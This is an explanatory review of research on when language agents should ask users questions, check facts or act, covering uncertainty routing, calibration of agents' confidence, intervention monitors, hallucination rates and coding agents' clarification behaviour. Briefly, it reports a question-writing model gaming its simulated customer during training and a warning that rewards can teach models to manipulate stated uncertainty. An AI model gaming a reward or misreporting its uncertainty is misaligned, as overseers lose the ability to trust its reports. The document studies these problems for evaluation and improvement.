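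Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the decisions in earlier τ-bench runs by what information the agent lacked, then corrected the labels by hand. Of 19,022 gaps, 89.1% concerned the world and 10.9% concerned what the user wanted. This split suggests that asking the user is the wrong remedy for most gaps, but it may understate how often asking would help. The largest group, with 6,438 gaps, consists of missing details such as user IDs and reservation numbers. Li and colleagues count these as facts about the world because a profile lookup can supply them, but an agent can't look up a profile without knowing whose it is. If the customer had to supply all of these details, the share concerning the world would fall to 55%.

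### From readings of a request to a decision

Before each decision, PROUR goes through five steps:

1. A language model reads the conversation and writes five separate guesses at the customer's goal.
2. For each guess, it proposes four next actions, such as a particular database call. The software pools the proposals and removes duplicates.
3. The model scores every action in the pool under each guess. This gives one probability distribution over actions for each guess.
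4. The software computes the entropy of the average distribution and splits it into the mutual information between goal and action and the average entropy that remains once the goal is fixed.
5. If the mutual information exceeds 0.25, the agent asks the user. If it does not, but the remaining entropy exceeds 0.20, the agent checks the facts. Otherwise it acts.

A separate model checks the facts. It can read the database but not change it, and it must cite its evidence or report that the evidence is insufficient. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds that best reproduced the labels on 240 decisions from shop tasks. Those labels depend on the type of information, so a missing email address is labeled as a fact to check even when only the customer can supply it.

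Suppose a traveller who is booked on a Friday morning flight writes, "Please put me on a later flight." The table uses three readings of this request instead of five, with invented probabilities for the next action.

| Reading of "later" | Move to Friday 18:00 | Move to Saturday 09:00 | Refuse the change | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later on Friday | 80% | 0 | 20% | 0.722 bits |
| On Saturday | 0 | 80% | 20% | 0.722 bits |
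| On Friday, after work | 80% | 0 | 20% | 0.722 bits |
| Average of the three | 53% | 27% | 20% | 1.457 bits |

Even with the goal fixed, 0.722 bits remain, because the agent doesn't know whether the ticket allows changes. The mutual information is 1.457 − 0.722 = 0.735 bits. This is above 0.25, so the agent asks which day the traveller wants. (Li and colleagues do not say whether they use bits or natural units. In natural units all these figures would be about 31% smaller, and the agent would make the same choices.)

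The first and third readings lead to the same action, so the difference between them adds nothing to the mutual information. PROUR would not ask a question just to tell them apart.

If the traveller replies "Friday", every reading gives the same distribution, so the mutual information falls to zero. The remaining uncertainty, 0.722 bits, is still above the 0.20 threshold, so the agent checks the fare rules. If the ticket allows changes, the probability of moving the traveller to the Friday flight might rise to 98%. That leaves 0.14 bits, which is below the threshold, so the agent makes the change.

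Both quantities were above their thresholds at the start. PROUR asks first in such cases because the fact worth checking may depend on the customer's goal. An agent has no reason to look for seats on Saturday if the traveller wants to leave on Friday. But asking first is not always best. If the ticket allows no changes, the agent will refuse whatever the traveller answers, and checking the fare rules first would have made the question unnecessary. PROUR uses fixed thresholds, so it does not compare the two options as a rule based on the value of information would.

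### Why the labels are reversed

Li and colleagues call the mutual information *aleatoric* uncertainty and the remaining entropy *epistemic* uncertainty. The usual analysis, including the BALD method of Houlsby and colleagues, reverses these labels. The arithmetic is the same, but BALD varies the model's parameters while keeping the question fixed, so disagreement shows what the model has not learned. PROUR instead varies the reading of the request and keeps the model fixed, so disagreement shows that the request is ambiguous.

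*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a question is ambiguous by adding different clarifications to it and comparing the model's answers. For the question "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might state that the country is the US. If the answers differ between clarifications, the original question was ambiguous. Hou and colleagues also tried an approach closer to the usual one, varying the worked examples in ChatGPT's prompt, but the part of the uncertainty estimate that should have measured ambiguity was hardly any higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones.

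The epistemic label is less reliable. Hou and colleagues treat the remaining entropy as epistemic because they assume ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they acknowledge that this departs from the traditional definition. An agent's remaining entropy can also be high because two actions are equally good, such as opening the customer's profile or the reservation first. PROUR would then start a check even though no important fact was missing. Li and colleagues say they use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" as practical labels for the source of the missing information.

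### Rewarding a question for what its answer reveals

The thresholds determine where PROUR looks for information, but not what it asks. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, writes the questions. Li and colleagues trained it with a reward adapted from Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, which appeared three months earlier. Deng and colleagues' system only questions the user, and it has no calculated trigger. After each database call, the model that writes the questions also decides whether to ask one. (Matsnev avoids such training by prompting the agent to state its own uncertainty.)

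The reward for a question Q that receives the answer A is

R = (1/L) [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)],

where G is a text of L tokens that describes the customer's true goal, and x is the conversation so far. It measures how much more probable the exchange makes the true goal. Without the division by L, its average over all possible goals and answers would be the mutual information between goal and answer, provided that the model's probabilities were right.

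In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. With one candidate question, the agent asks the customer to confirm the exchange. The answer repeats what the agent already knows, the average log-probability of the goal falls from −3.26 to −3.32, and the reward is −0.05. With another, the agent asks how the customer wants to pay. The customer gives the gift card number, and the average rises to −2.62, meaning the typical probability of each token in the goal rises from 3.8% to 7.3%. The reward is 0.65. Staying silent earns zero, so the model learns that asking a pointless question is worse than asking nothing.

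This reward measures how predictable the goal's text becomes, not how useful the answer is. A gift card number is almost impossible to guess, so a question that elicits one probably gets a higher reward than a question that settles an important yes-or-no preference.

Subtracting the earlier probability of the goal from the final one improved the results. Deng and colleagues tested their trained model with a Qwen3-8B agent, which succeeded in 17.8% of tasks, compared with 15.4% when nobody asked extra questions. Success fell below that baseline with both alternative rewards, to 12.8% when they rewarded only the final probability and 13.2% when another language model judged the quality of the questions.

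In early experiments, the model also exploited the simulated customer by repeatedly asking whether it had anything to add, which prompted it to reveal the next part of the goal. Deng and colleagues therefore trained the model with a stricter simulated customer that discloses details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

Li and colleagues use this reward only for questions to the user. For checks, they replace the customer's goal with the next database call in a reference solution, so a check earns a reward if its result makes that call more probable. They acknowledge that other calls may be equally valid. Both rewards require a known right answer, which is available only in training. In deployment, the entropy calculation triggers the question, and training influences its wording.

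### What the routing added

Li and colleagues trained the question writer on 500 shop conversations. They tested PROUR on 115 other shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. They used no airline data for training or for choosing thresholds. The small model Qwen3-8B played the agent and the customer, checked the facts and produced the readings. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Shop | Airline | Average | Steps per task |
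|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.80% | 18.00% | 17.40% | 28.90 |
| Ask-before-Plan, an earlier method that asks the user | 23.19% | 24.00% | 23.60% | 23.50 |
| Deng and colleagues' method | 21.70% | 24.00% | 22.85% | 23.55 |
| VerifiAgent, an earlier method that checks facts | 19.13% | 26.00% | 22.57% | 43.01 |
| PROUR, questions only | 24.30% | 26.00% | 25.15% | 23.20 |
| PROUR, checks only | 15.70% | 30.00% | 22.85% | 30.70 |
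| PROUR, with a prompt instead of the entropy calculation | 23.50% | 28.00% | 25.75% | 23.39 |
| PROUR | 27.00% | 29.33% | 28.17% | 21.33 |

PROUR averaged 4.57 points more than Ask-before-Plan, the best earlier method, and took 2.17 fewer steps. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of the 4.57-point lead would be about 3 points, so the lead could be partly chance. Differences in set-up can also produce gaps this large. In Li and colleagues' version, Deng and colleagues' method scored 22.85%, about 5 points more than Deng and colleagues reported with the same models.

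Asking the user helped more than checking facts on retail tasks, but less on airline tasks. The version of PROUR that could only check facts scored slightly higher on airline tasks than the full system, but only by one run in 150.

PROUR kept more than three-quarters of its improvement over the agent alone when the entropy calculation was replaced by a prompt telling the model to choose between asking, checking and acting. But the calculation led to better choices. On 240 labelled airline decisions, it scored 74% on macro-F1, compared with 54% for the prompt. Macro-F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and averages the result over the three choices. The gap in macro-F1 is stronger evidence for the calculation than the 2.4-point difference in task success.

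Training the question writer mattered more. PROUR averaged 22.51% with the same small model untrained, so training added 5.7 points. Most of this gain came from airline tasks, where success rose from 20.67% to 29.33% even though the model had trained only on shop tasks. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did about as well at writing questions without special training, with an average of 28.80%.

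Li and colleagues then gave PROUR stronger agents without retraining the question writer or changing the thresholds.

| Agent | Alone | PROUR, untrained Qwen3-8B writes the questions | PROUR, trained Qwen3-1.7B writes the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.40% | 24.05% | 28.17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.19% | 38.65% | 40.25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.12% | 46.90% | 48.20% |

PROUR raised success by 11 to 15 points with every agent, which is more convincing than a gain with any single agent. But the trained question writer beat the untrained one by 4.1 points with the weakest agent and by only 1.3 with the strongest, so most of the gain with stronger agents came from the rest of the system.

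The thresholds do not carry over between models as well. When GLM-4-32B both served as the agent and estimated the uncertainty, PROUR succeeded in 33.26% of tasks with the thresholds for Qwen3-8B and 37.00% with thresholds chosen for GLM-4-32B (0.20 and 0.08). Developers who change the model that estimates the uncertainty will therefore need a new set of labelled decisions.

PROUR's lead was narrower on τ³-bench, a newer version of the benchmark with corrected tasks. It averaged 29.00% across shop, airline and telecoms tasks, compared with 27.23% for VerifiAgent and 16.98% for the agent alone. PROUR did best on shop and telecoms tasks, but on airline tasks it scored 30%, compared with 36% for the version that used a prompt instead of the calculation.

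The saving in steps doesn't account for the calculation, which takes 30 model calls per decision. If PROUR makes the calculation at each of its 21.33 steps, that comes to about 640 calls per task. Li and colleagues found that they could stop making the calculation early. With at most 16 calculations per task, success was 29.42%, and the time per task fell from 697 to 559 seconds. With only one calculation, success was 18.37%, hardly better than the agent alone.

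### Small models and simulated customers

More information helps only an agent that can use it. Deng and colleagues tested this by having the simulated customer state the whole goal at the start. The Qwen3-8B agent still succeeded in only 18.0% of tasks, so most of its failures had causes other than missing information from the user. In one conversation they describe, a customer set a $600 limit for an upgrade, and the agent bought the upgrade before asking what the limit covered. PROUR avoids this mistake by calculating its uncertainty before each action.

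Larger models leave less room for improvement. *XYEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 90.0% of airline tasks and 89.5% of shop tasks on τ²-bench, another version of the benchmark. Li and colleagues did not test PROUR with an agent that strong, but it might still help such an agent when users are wrong about the facts. When the simulated users in *XYEval* made misleading suggestions, success on airline tasks fell from 90.0% to 52.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 86.0% to 64.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

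Language models played the customers in all these tests. Li and colleagues tested every method with the same simulated customer, so the simulation alone does not explain PROUR's lead, but that lead might differ with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were more cooperative and gave more information at the start.

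This could bias a test of PROUR in either direction. Good questions would look less valuable than they are if the customer volunteers everything, because the agent has little left to ask, and more valuable if the customer answers every question patiently and exactly. Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured the first effect in *UserProxyBench* by pairing one agent, GPT-5.5, with seven simulated customers. The simulated customers' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. In successful conversations where this happened, the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions and made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulated customer.

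Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers both underestimated and overestimated how often an agent succeeds with people in the United States. On shop tasks where the agent had failed every time with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the results of only five simulated runs each.

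According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page that ranks agents on the original version, 24 of the 50 airline tasks also have known faults, such as wrong answer keys. An agent may therefore fail even if it asks a sensible question and books the right flight.

### When every reading shares one mistake

PROUR's trigger, like others based on disagreement, misses an error that all the samples share. Suppose the traveller wants to leave on Saturday, but all five readings of the request have Friday. The mutual information is zero, so PROUR does not ask. It checks the fare rules, finds that the ticket allows changes, and becomes more confident in moving the traveller to the wrong flight. The check can't correct the mistake because the agent is checking facts for a goal the traveller does not have.

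Samples sometimes miss a reading by chance. If the model produces the Saturday reading 20% of the time, five independent samples will all miss it 33% of the time. More samples would help then, but not if the model never produces that reading. A user's confident but misleading suggestion might cause the same problem by pulling every reading towards one wrong action.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the same problem in factual questions. They tested whether semantic entropy could distinguish correct answers from errors that a model repeated in all 15 sampled answers. The AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied, but about as many of the consistent ones. As models improve, a growing share of their errors may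 therefore be ones that disagreement between samples does not reveal.

PROUR's own measurements are compatible with this. Its average total uncertainty fell from 0.58 to 0.11 over the first 16 steps of a task, yet it failed nearly 72% of the tasks. Some of those failures must have other causes, such as breaking company rules, but low uncertainty did not indicate that the agent was about to succeed.

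A second model can help detect consistent errors, because different models tend to make different ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer in every sample. Tan and colleagues detected more of the consistent errors when they combined internal signals from the two models. PROUR takes all five of its readings from one model. Using several models would be a natural extension, but would require new thresholds.

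As another safeguard, the airline's rules require the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before some changes. PROUR treats this as an ordinary action that does not depend on uncertainty. If the agent asks, "Shall I move you to the 18:00 flight on Friday?", the customer can correct it even if all five readings were wrong.

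## Whether language agents' stated confidence can be trusted to trigger a question

PROUR needs 30 model calls to estimate its uncertainty before a decision. Matsnev gets an estimate from a single call by adding instructions to the agent's prompt. At each step, the agent states its doubt about the request on a scale from 0 to 1, then chooses an action and states its confidence in that action. If the doubt reaches a threshold, normally 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting.

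On the prompt's scale, a doubt of 0 means that the request has exactly one correct reading, 0.5 means that the user has probably left out a preference, and 1 means that critical details are missing. An agent shopping for a shirt might be 90% confident in its next search but state a doubt of 0.7 because the customer gave no size. It would then ask for the size despite its confidence in the search.

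### Two figures compared with one

Matsnev tested the method with GPT-5.1 and four open models on two simulated benchmarks, WebShop (online shopping) and ALFWorld (household chores described in text). Half the tasks lacked a detail, as in "put a mug somewhere". If an agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full request and continued.

Two baseline prompts invited the agent to ask about ambiguous requests, but they collected only one confidence figure per step and had no threshold. ReAct+UE discarded the figure after each step, while Uncertainty-Aware Memory (UAM) kept it in the agent's history.

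The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that concerned vague requests) with recall (the share of vague requests that the agent asked about):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table averages Matsnev's results over the five models and adds an agent that always asks. "Correct" is the share of tasks in which the agent asked about a vague request or did not ask about a clear one.

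| Method | Household F1 | Household correct | Shop F1 | Shop correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct+UE | 0.39 | 58% | 0.18 | 32% |
| UAM | 0.50 | 63% | 0.21 | 29% |
| Separate doubt and confidence | 0.68 | 68% | 0.46 | 49% |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

On household tasks, Matsnev's method had an F1 73% higher than ReAct+UE's and 36% higher than UAM's. But an agent that always asked would have had almost the same F1 as Matsnev's method, because half of the requests were vague. The share of correct decisions is better evidence that the stated doubt carries some information about household requests. On shopping tasks, the method did no better than random guessing.

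GPT-5.1 had the lowest F1 in the shop, at 0.15. It asked about only 11% of the vague requests, and 73% of its questions were about clear ones. Detailed requests are harder to match, so the agent may have been reacting to disappointing search results rather than to missing details.

The extra instructions may also distract the agent. Across these two benchmarks and three ordinary ones, average task success was 28.6% with ReAct+UE, 27.8% with UAM and 27.0% with Matsnev's prompt. Matsnev attributes the decline to agents reasoning about the request instead of the task. Differences this small could be due to chance, since each combination of model and benchmark had at most 100 tasks. Some individual changes were much larger. When Matsnev's prompt replaced ReAct+UE, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's success on the altered household tasks fell from 54.0% to 22.9%, while GLM-4.7's success in the altered shop rose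 from 11.2% to 19.0%.

Lowering the threshold to 0.25 hardly changed the average F1, but raising it to 0.75 cut the average to 0.50 on household tasks and 0.29 in the shop. The effect differed widely between models. At 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked questions on 4% of the vague household requests, down from 48%, while DeepSeek's household F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.88. The same number evidently means different things coming from different models, so developers would have to choose a threshold for each one.

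Matsnev also tested whether confidence in actions predicts that a run will fail. GPT-5.1's confidence at the end of a run was too high on every benchmark, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. Multiplying the confidence figures from all the steps seemed to predict failure well on ordinary household tasks, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. But random numbers in place of the confidence figures gave 0.92 to 0.94, and one divided by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. Failed runs were longer, and a product of more numbers below 1 is smaller, so the score mostly reflected the length of the run. (Matsnev's printed formula takes a root that would largely cancel this effect, but random numbers could hardly have scored so well if the experiment had used it.)

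### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated task

Multiplying confidence figures can mislead even when each figure is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and fails if any step fails.

| How errors occur | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independently | 35% |
| Always together | 90% |
| Never two in the same run | 0 |

Errors might occur together if every step depended on the same reading of the request. In the last row, the ten 10% risks never overlap, so they add up to certain failure. An agent that reported 90% confidence at every step would be calibrated in all three cases.

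For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the chance that both succeed as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes. Two steps at 90% give 81% if ρ is 0 and 90% if ρ is 1. Multiplication is exact only if each factor is the probability that a step succeeds *given that all earlier steps succeeded*. Even then, the product is the wrong estimate for an agent that can repair its mistakes.

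Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, where a planning program can judge whether each action moves the agent further from its goal. For a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but 62% of runs completed those steps without an error. After 50 steps the figures were 14% and 27%. Errors therefore tended to occur in the same runs, so multiplying even accurate step probabilities underestimates the chance of an error-free run.

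Overconfidence has the opposite effect and can be much stronger. When Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions, the average calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains.

### Confidence over fifty steps

An agent can avoid multiplication by forecasting at every step whether the whole task will succeed. To score such forecasts, Lin and colleagues propose the *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error* (TC-ECE). They sort the forecasts from all steps of all runs into ten bins by size and compute

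TC-ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) |sₘ − rₘ|,

where bin m holds nₘ of the n forecasts, rₘ is their average, and sₘ is the share that came from runs that eventually succeeded.

The stated forecasts were compared with a baseline that used only the step number and estimated from other runs how often runs succeed after reaching that step. The questions in the table come from HotpotQA, with a limit of 6 steps, and the household tasks come from ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps.

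| Task and model | TC-ECE, stated | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Household, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Household, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

The step number was a better guide on household tasks because successful runs ended early and failing ones continued towards the limit. Runs on the easiest type of chore averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time, while runs on the hardest averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. Llama's forecasts ranked runs worse than chance, since they tended to be higher in runs that failed.

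Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same HotpotQA questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%), but its TC-ECE was 0.248, about twice Qwen's. Its forecasts still ranked runs better than the step number did, though the step number carried almost no information because most of Gemini's runs were short. Lin and colleagues did not test Gemini on the 50-step tasks, so the evidence on long runs comes from two small models.

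TC-ECE can also hide errors by pooling steps. Suppose an agent always forecasts 60%, and the true success rate is 80% for its early forecasts and 40% for an equal number of late ones. The two errors cancel, so TC-ECE is zero. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the average forecast minus the actual success rate, separately for early and late steps. The table gives these gaps in percentage points.

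| Task and model | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Qwen2.5-32B | −10 | +29 |
| Questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +25 | +61 |
| Household, Qwen3.5-9B | −12 | +42 |
| Household, Llama-3.1-8B | +30 | +83 |

All four models were far too confident late in a run, although Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 forecasts. A likely reason is that their forecasts did not account for how long the run had already lasted. Most successful runs of a household task end before step 45, so a run still going at that point is less likely to succeed.

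Developers can recalibrate the forecasts by replacing each with the success rate observed for similar forecasts. For Llama, this reduced calibration error (TC-ECE) to less than 0.001, but only by moving nearly every forecast to 11%, the share of all forecasts that came from successful runs. (Llama succeeded in 32% of its runs, but the failed runs were longer and so contributed more forecasts.) Because the recalibrated forecasts were almost all the same, they were useless for choosing which run to interrupt.

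A rule based on the step number would usually interrupt too late. In household runs with an error, the first error came about 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama. At that step, their average confidence in the action was 86% and 84%, so a trigger set to fire below 80% would usually not have fired. About 60% of the time, the agents undid the damage and got back to where they had been. But only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps spent on recovery.

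### When a likely failure does not justify intervening

Even an accurate forecast of failure does not establish whether help would improve the outcome. That depends on the intervention advantage, which is the expected utility of intervening now minus the expected utility of continuing.

Suppose an agent scores 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for giving up, and loses 0.05 for calling a person. Two booking agents each have an 80% chance of failing, so continuing has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 for both.

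| Why the agent will probably fail | Chance that a person succeeds | Value of calling | Intervention advantage | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps misreading the payment form | 90% | 0.75 | 1.35 | Call |
| The flight has probably sold out | 20% | −0.65 | −0.05 | Give up |

A threshold on the risk of failure works only when a higher risk always means a larger benefit from intervening.

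Lin and colleagues take the concept from *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which tested it in ALFWorld. The study replayed runs to a chosen step, then tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting, each from the same state. When the predicted risk of failure exceeded 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained several monitors with the same inputs and learning method, changing only what each one learned to predict. They scored the monitors by *regret*, the average utility lost compared with the best option in hindsight.

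| What the monitor predicts | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail | 0.513 |
| Intervention advantage | 0.152 |
| Utility of handing over | 0.094 |
| Utility of handing over and utility of continuing | 0.069 |

Intervention advantage alone was not the best target because it compares only two options, so it can't show when both are worse than quitting. In a related test, recalibration reduced the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged at 0.318, because it kept the scores in the same order.

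The expert in those tests was idealised, so Zhang and colleagues ran 300 new tasks in which a stronger model, GPT-5.4, could take over. A rule triggered by predicted failure handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the outcomes of handovers handed over only 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. Its average utility was still only 0.03 higher than quitting every task immediately, and part of its lead may come from quitting at better moments rather than better handovers.

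The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the only intervention was having the model check its own answer. Zhang and colleagues have withdrawn an earlier test in which one model repaired another's work, because the test's baseline did not follow the procedure they used in deployment. The results here do not depend on that test.

Interventions can also ruin runs that would have succeeded. For Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, the resulting change in the success rate is

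pr − (1 − p)d,

where p is the share of runs that fail without intervention, r is the share of those that intervening rescues, and d is the share of successful runs that it disrupts. Intervening helps only if p exceeds d/(r + d).

Vasudev and colleagues' monitor predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, even the least harmful version of this intervention reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5%, while GLM-4.7's stayed at 70.3%. In a pilot on household tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time, and intervening rescued 12% of failures but disrupted 56% of successes. At the pilot's rates, intervening helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, and the predicted gain for Qwen3-8B is about 4.5 points. In the full test, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 points.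 Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates in a pilot of about 50 tasks before deployment.

### How often current models guess

Before an agent can ask for a missing fact, it has to recognise that it doesn't know it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, test this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which models may decline to answer. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, reports a *hallucination rate*:

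wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. It can't distinguish a deliberate guess from a sincere mistake.

At launch, *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Hallucination rates now vary widely among leading models. In the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest rates, at 4% each. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of about 57%, since the rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions not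 answered correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

A low rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The rate can also change quickly between model generations. On the earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. That 51% is not directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%, because the current set leaves out questions that had become too easy.

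Training rewards are one reason models guess. If a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores 0. A model trained this way learns to always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance only when the chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, as in the net score, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

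Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that it makes models more overconfident and their stated confidence less reliable. They also point to a cause other than rewards, citing a proof that a language model calibrated to its training text must invent some facts, at a rate that depends on how many facts appear only once in that text.

Developers can also train agents to be more cautious. With R-tuning, they sort questions by whether the model already answers them correctly, then train it to add "sure" or "unsure" to its answers accordingly. Lin and colleagues describe another method, which brings intervention advantage into training by rewarding an agent for stopping runs that would have failed and penalising it for stopping runs that would have succeeded. They warn that such rewards can teach a model to manipulate its stated uncertainty without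 correcting the underlying errors. Matsnev favours training over prompts and cites SAGE-Agent, a project in which training raised a small model's accuracy at clarification from 36.5% to 65.2%.

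## Coding agents that stop to ask

A coding agent trained to ask when a request is ambiguous can do so without calculating or stating a figure for its uncertainty. Anthropic trains its Claude models this way. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, reads files, edits programs and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how often Claude Code stops in ordinary use and reports no numerical trigger.

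### How often Claude Code stops, and why

Anthropic analysed 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more often as complexity rose, but its questions increased faster. Cosmic, a software vendor that summarised the study, reports that on the most complex goals Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. Claude rated the complexity of each user's goal because Anthropic's researchers could not read the sessions for privacy reasons. Anthropic gives editing a line of code as an example of minimal complexity and writing a compiler as an example of high complexity.

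Claude also grouped the reasons for stopping, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

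The last two reasons don't require any doubt about what the user wants, since an agent can lack a password and still be certain of what it would do with one. People most often interrupted agents to supply missing technical context or correct them (32% of interruptions). In some of those cases, the agent probably should have asked first.

Anthropic interprets the rise in questions as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. Longer turns could also explain part of the rise. An agent that asked at random on 1% of its steps, regardless of its uncertainty, would ask in about 10% of ten-step turns and 18% of twenty-step turns. Longer turns would also lead to more interruptions by people, which did increase.

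Product features such as Claude Code's Plan Mode, in which the agent discusses a plan before it acts, may add to the number of stops. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* compares the agent in that mode to a simple chatbot. The comparison may also be circular, because Claude judged both the complexity of the goals and the reasons for the stops. If a transcript full of questions looks more complex to Claude, rated complexity will rise with the number of questions whatever the task. A better test is to remove information from some requests, leave others complete, and see which ones the agent asks about.

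### Asking when details are missing

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, ran this test on 500 real reports of software problems. A language model reduced each report to a vague summary. The agent received either the summary or the full report and could question a simulated user who had the full version. One prompt said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and another said asking was critical to success.

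| Model | Missed, mild prompt | Needless, mild prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

"Missed" is the share of vague summaries that the agent did not ask about, and "needless" is the share of full reports that it did ask about. For Sonnet 3.5 and Llama, the stronger prompt acted like a lower threshold for asking, with fewer misses but more needless questions. Sonnet 4 improved on both measures, so the prompt must have made it better at telling vague summaries from full reports. Qwen never asked, whatever the prompt. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the test counted only questions in the first three turns.

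Many gaps appear after the agent has started work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) therefore hides three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. A tool reveals a detail only if the agent asks about it. The table covers the 150 programming tasks, and success means solving the task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Gaps asked about | Questions that concerned a gap | Success when told everything | Success when it had to ask |
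|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 23.5% | 56.5% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 52.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 47.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 26.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

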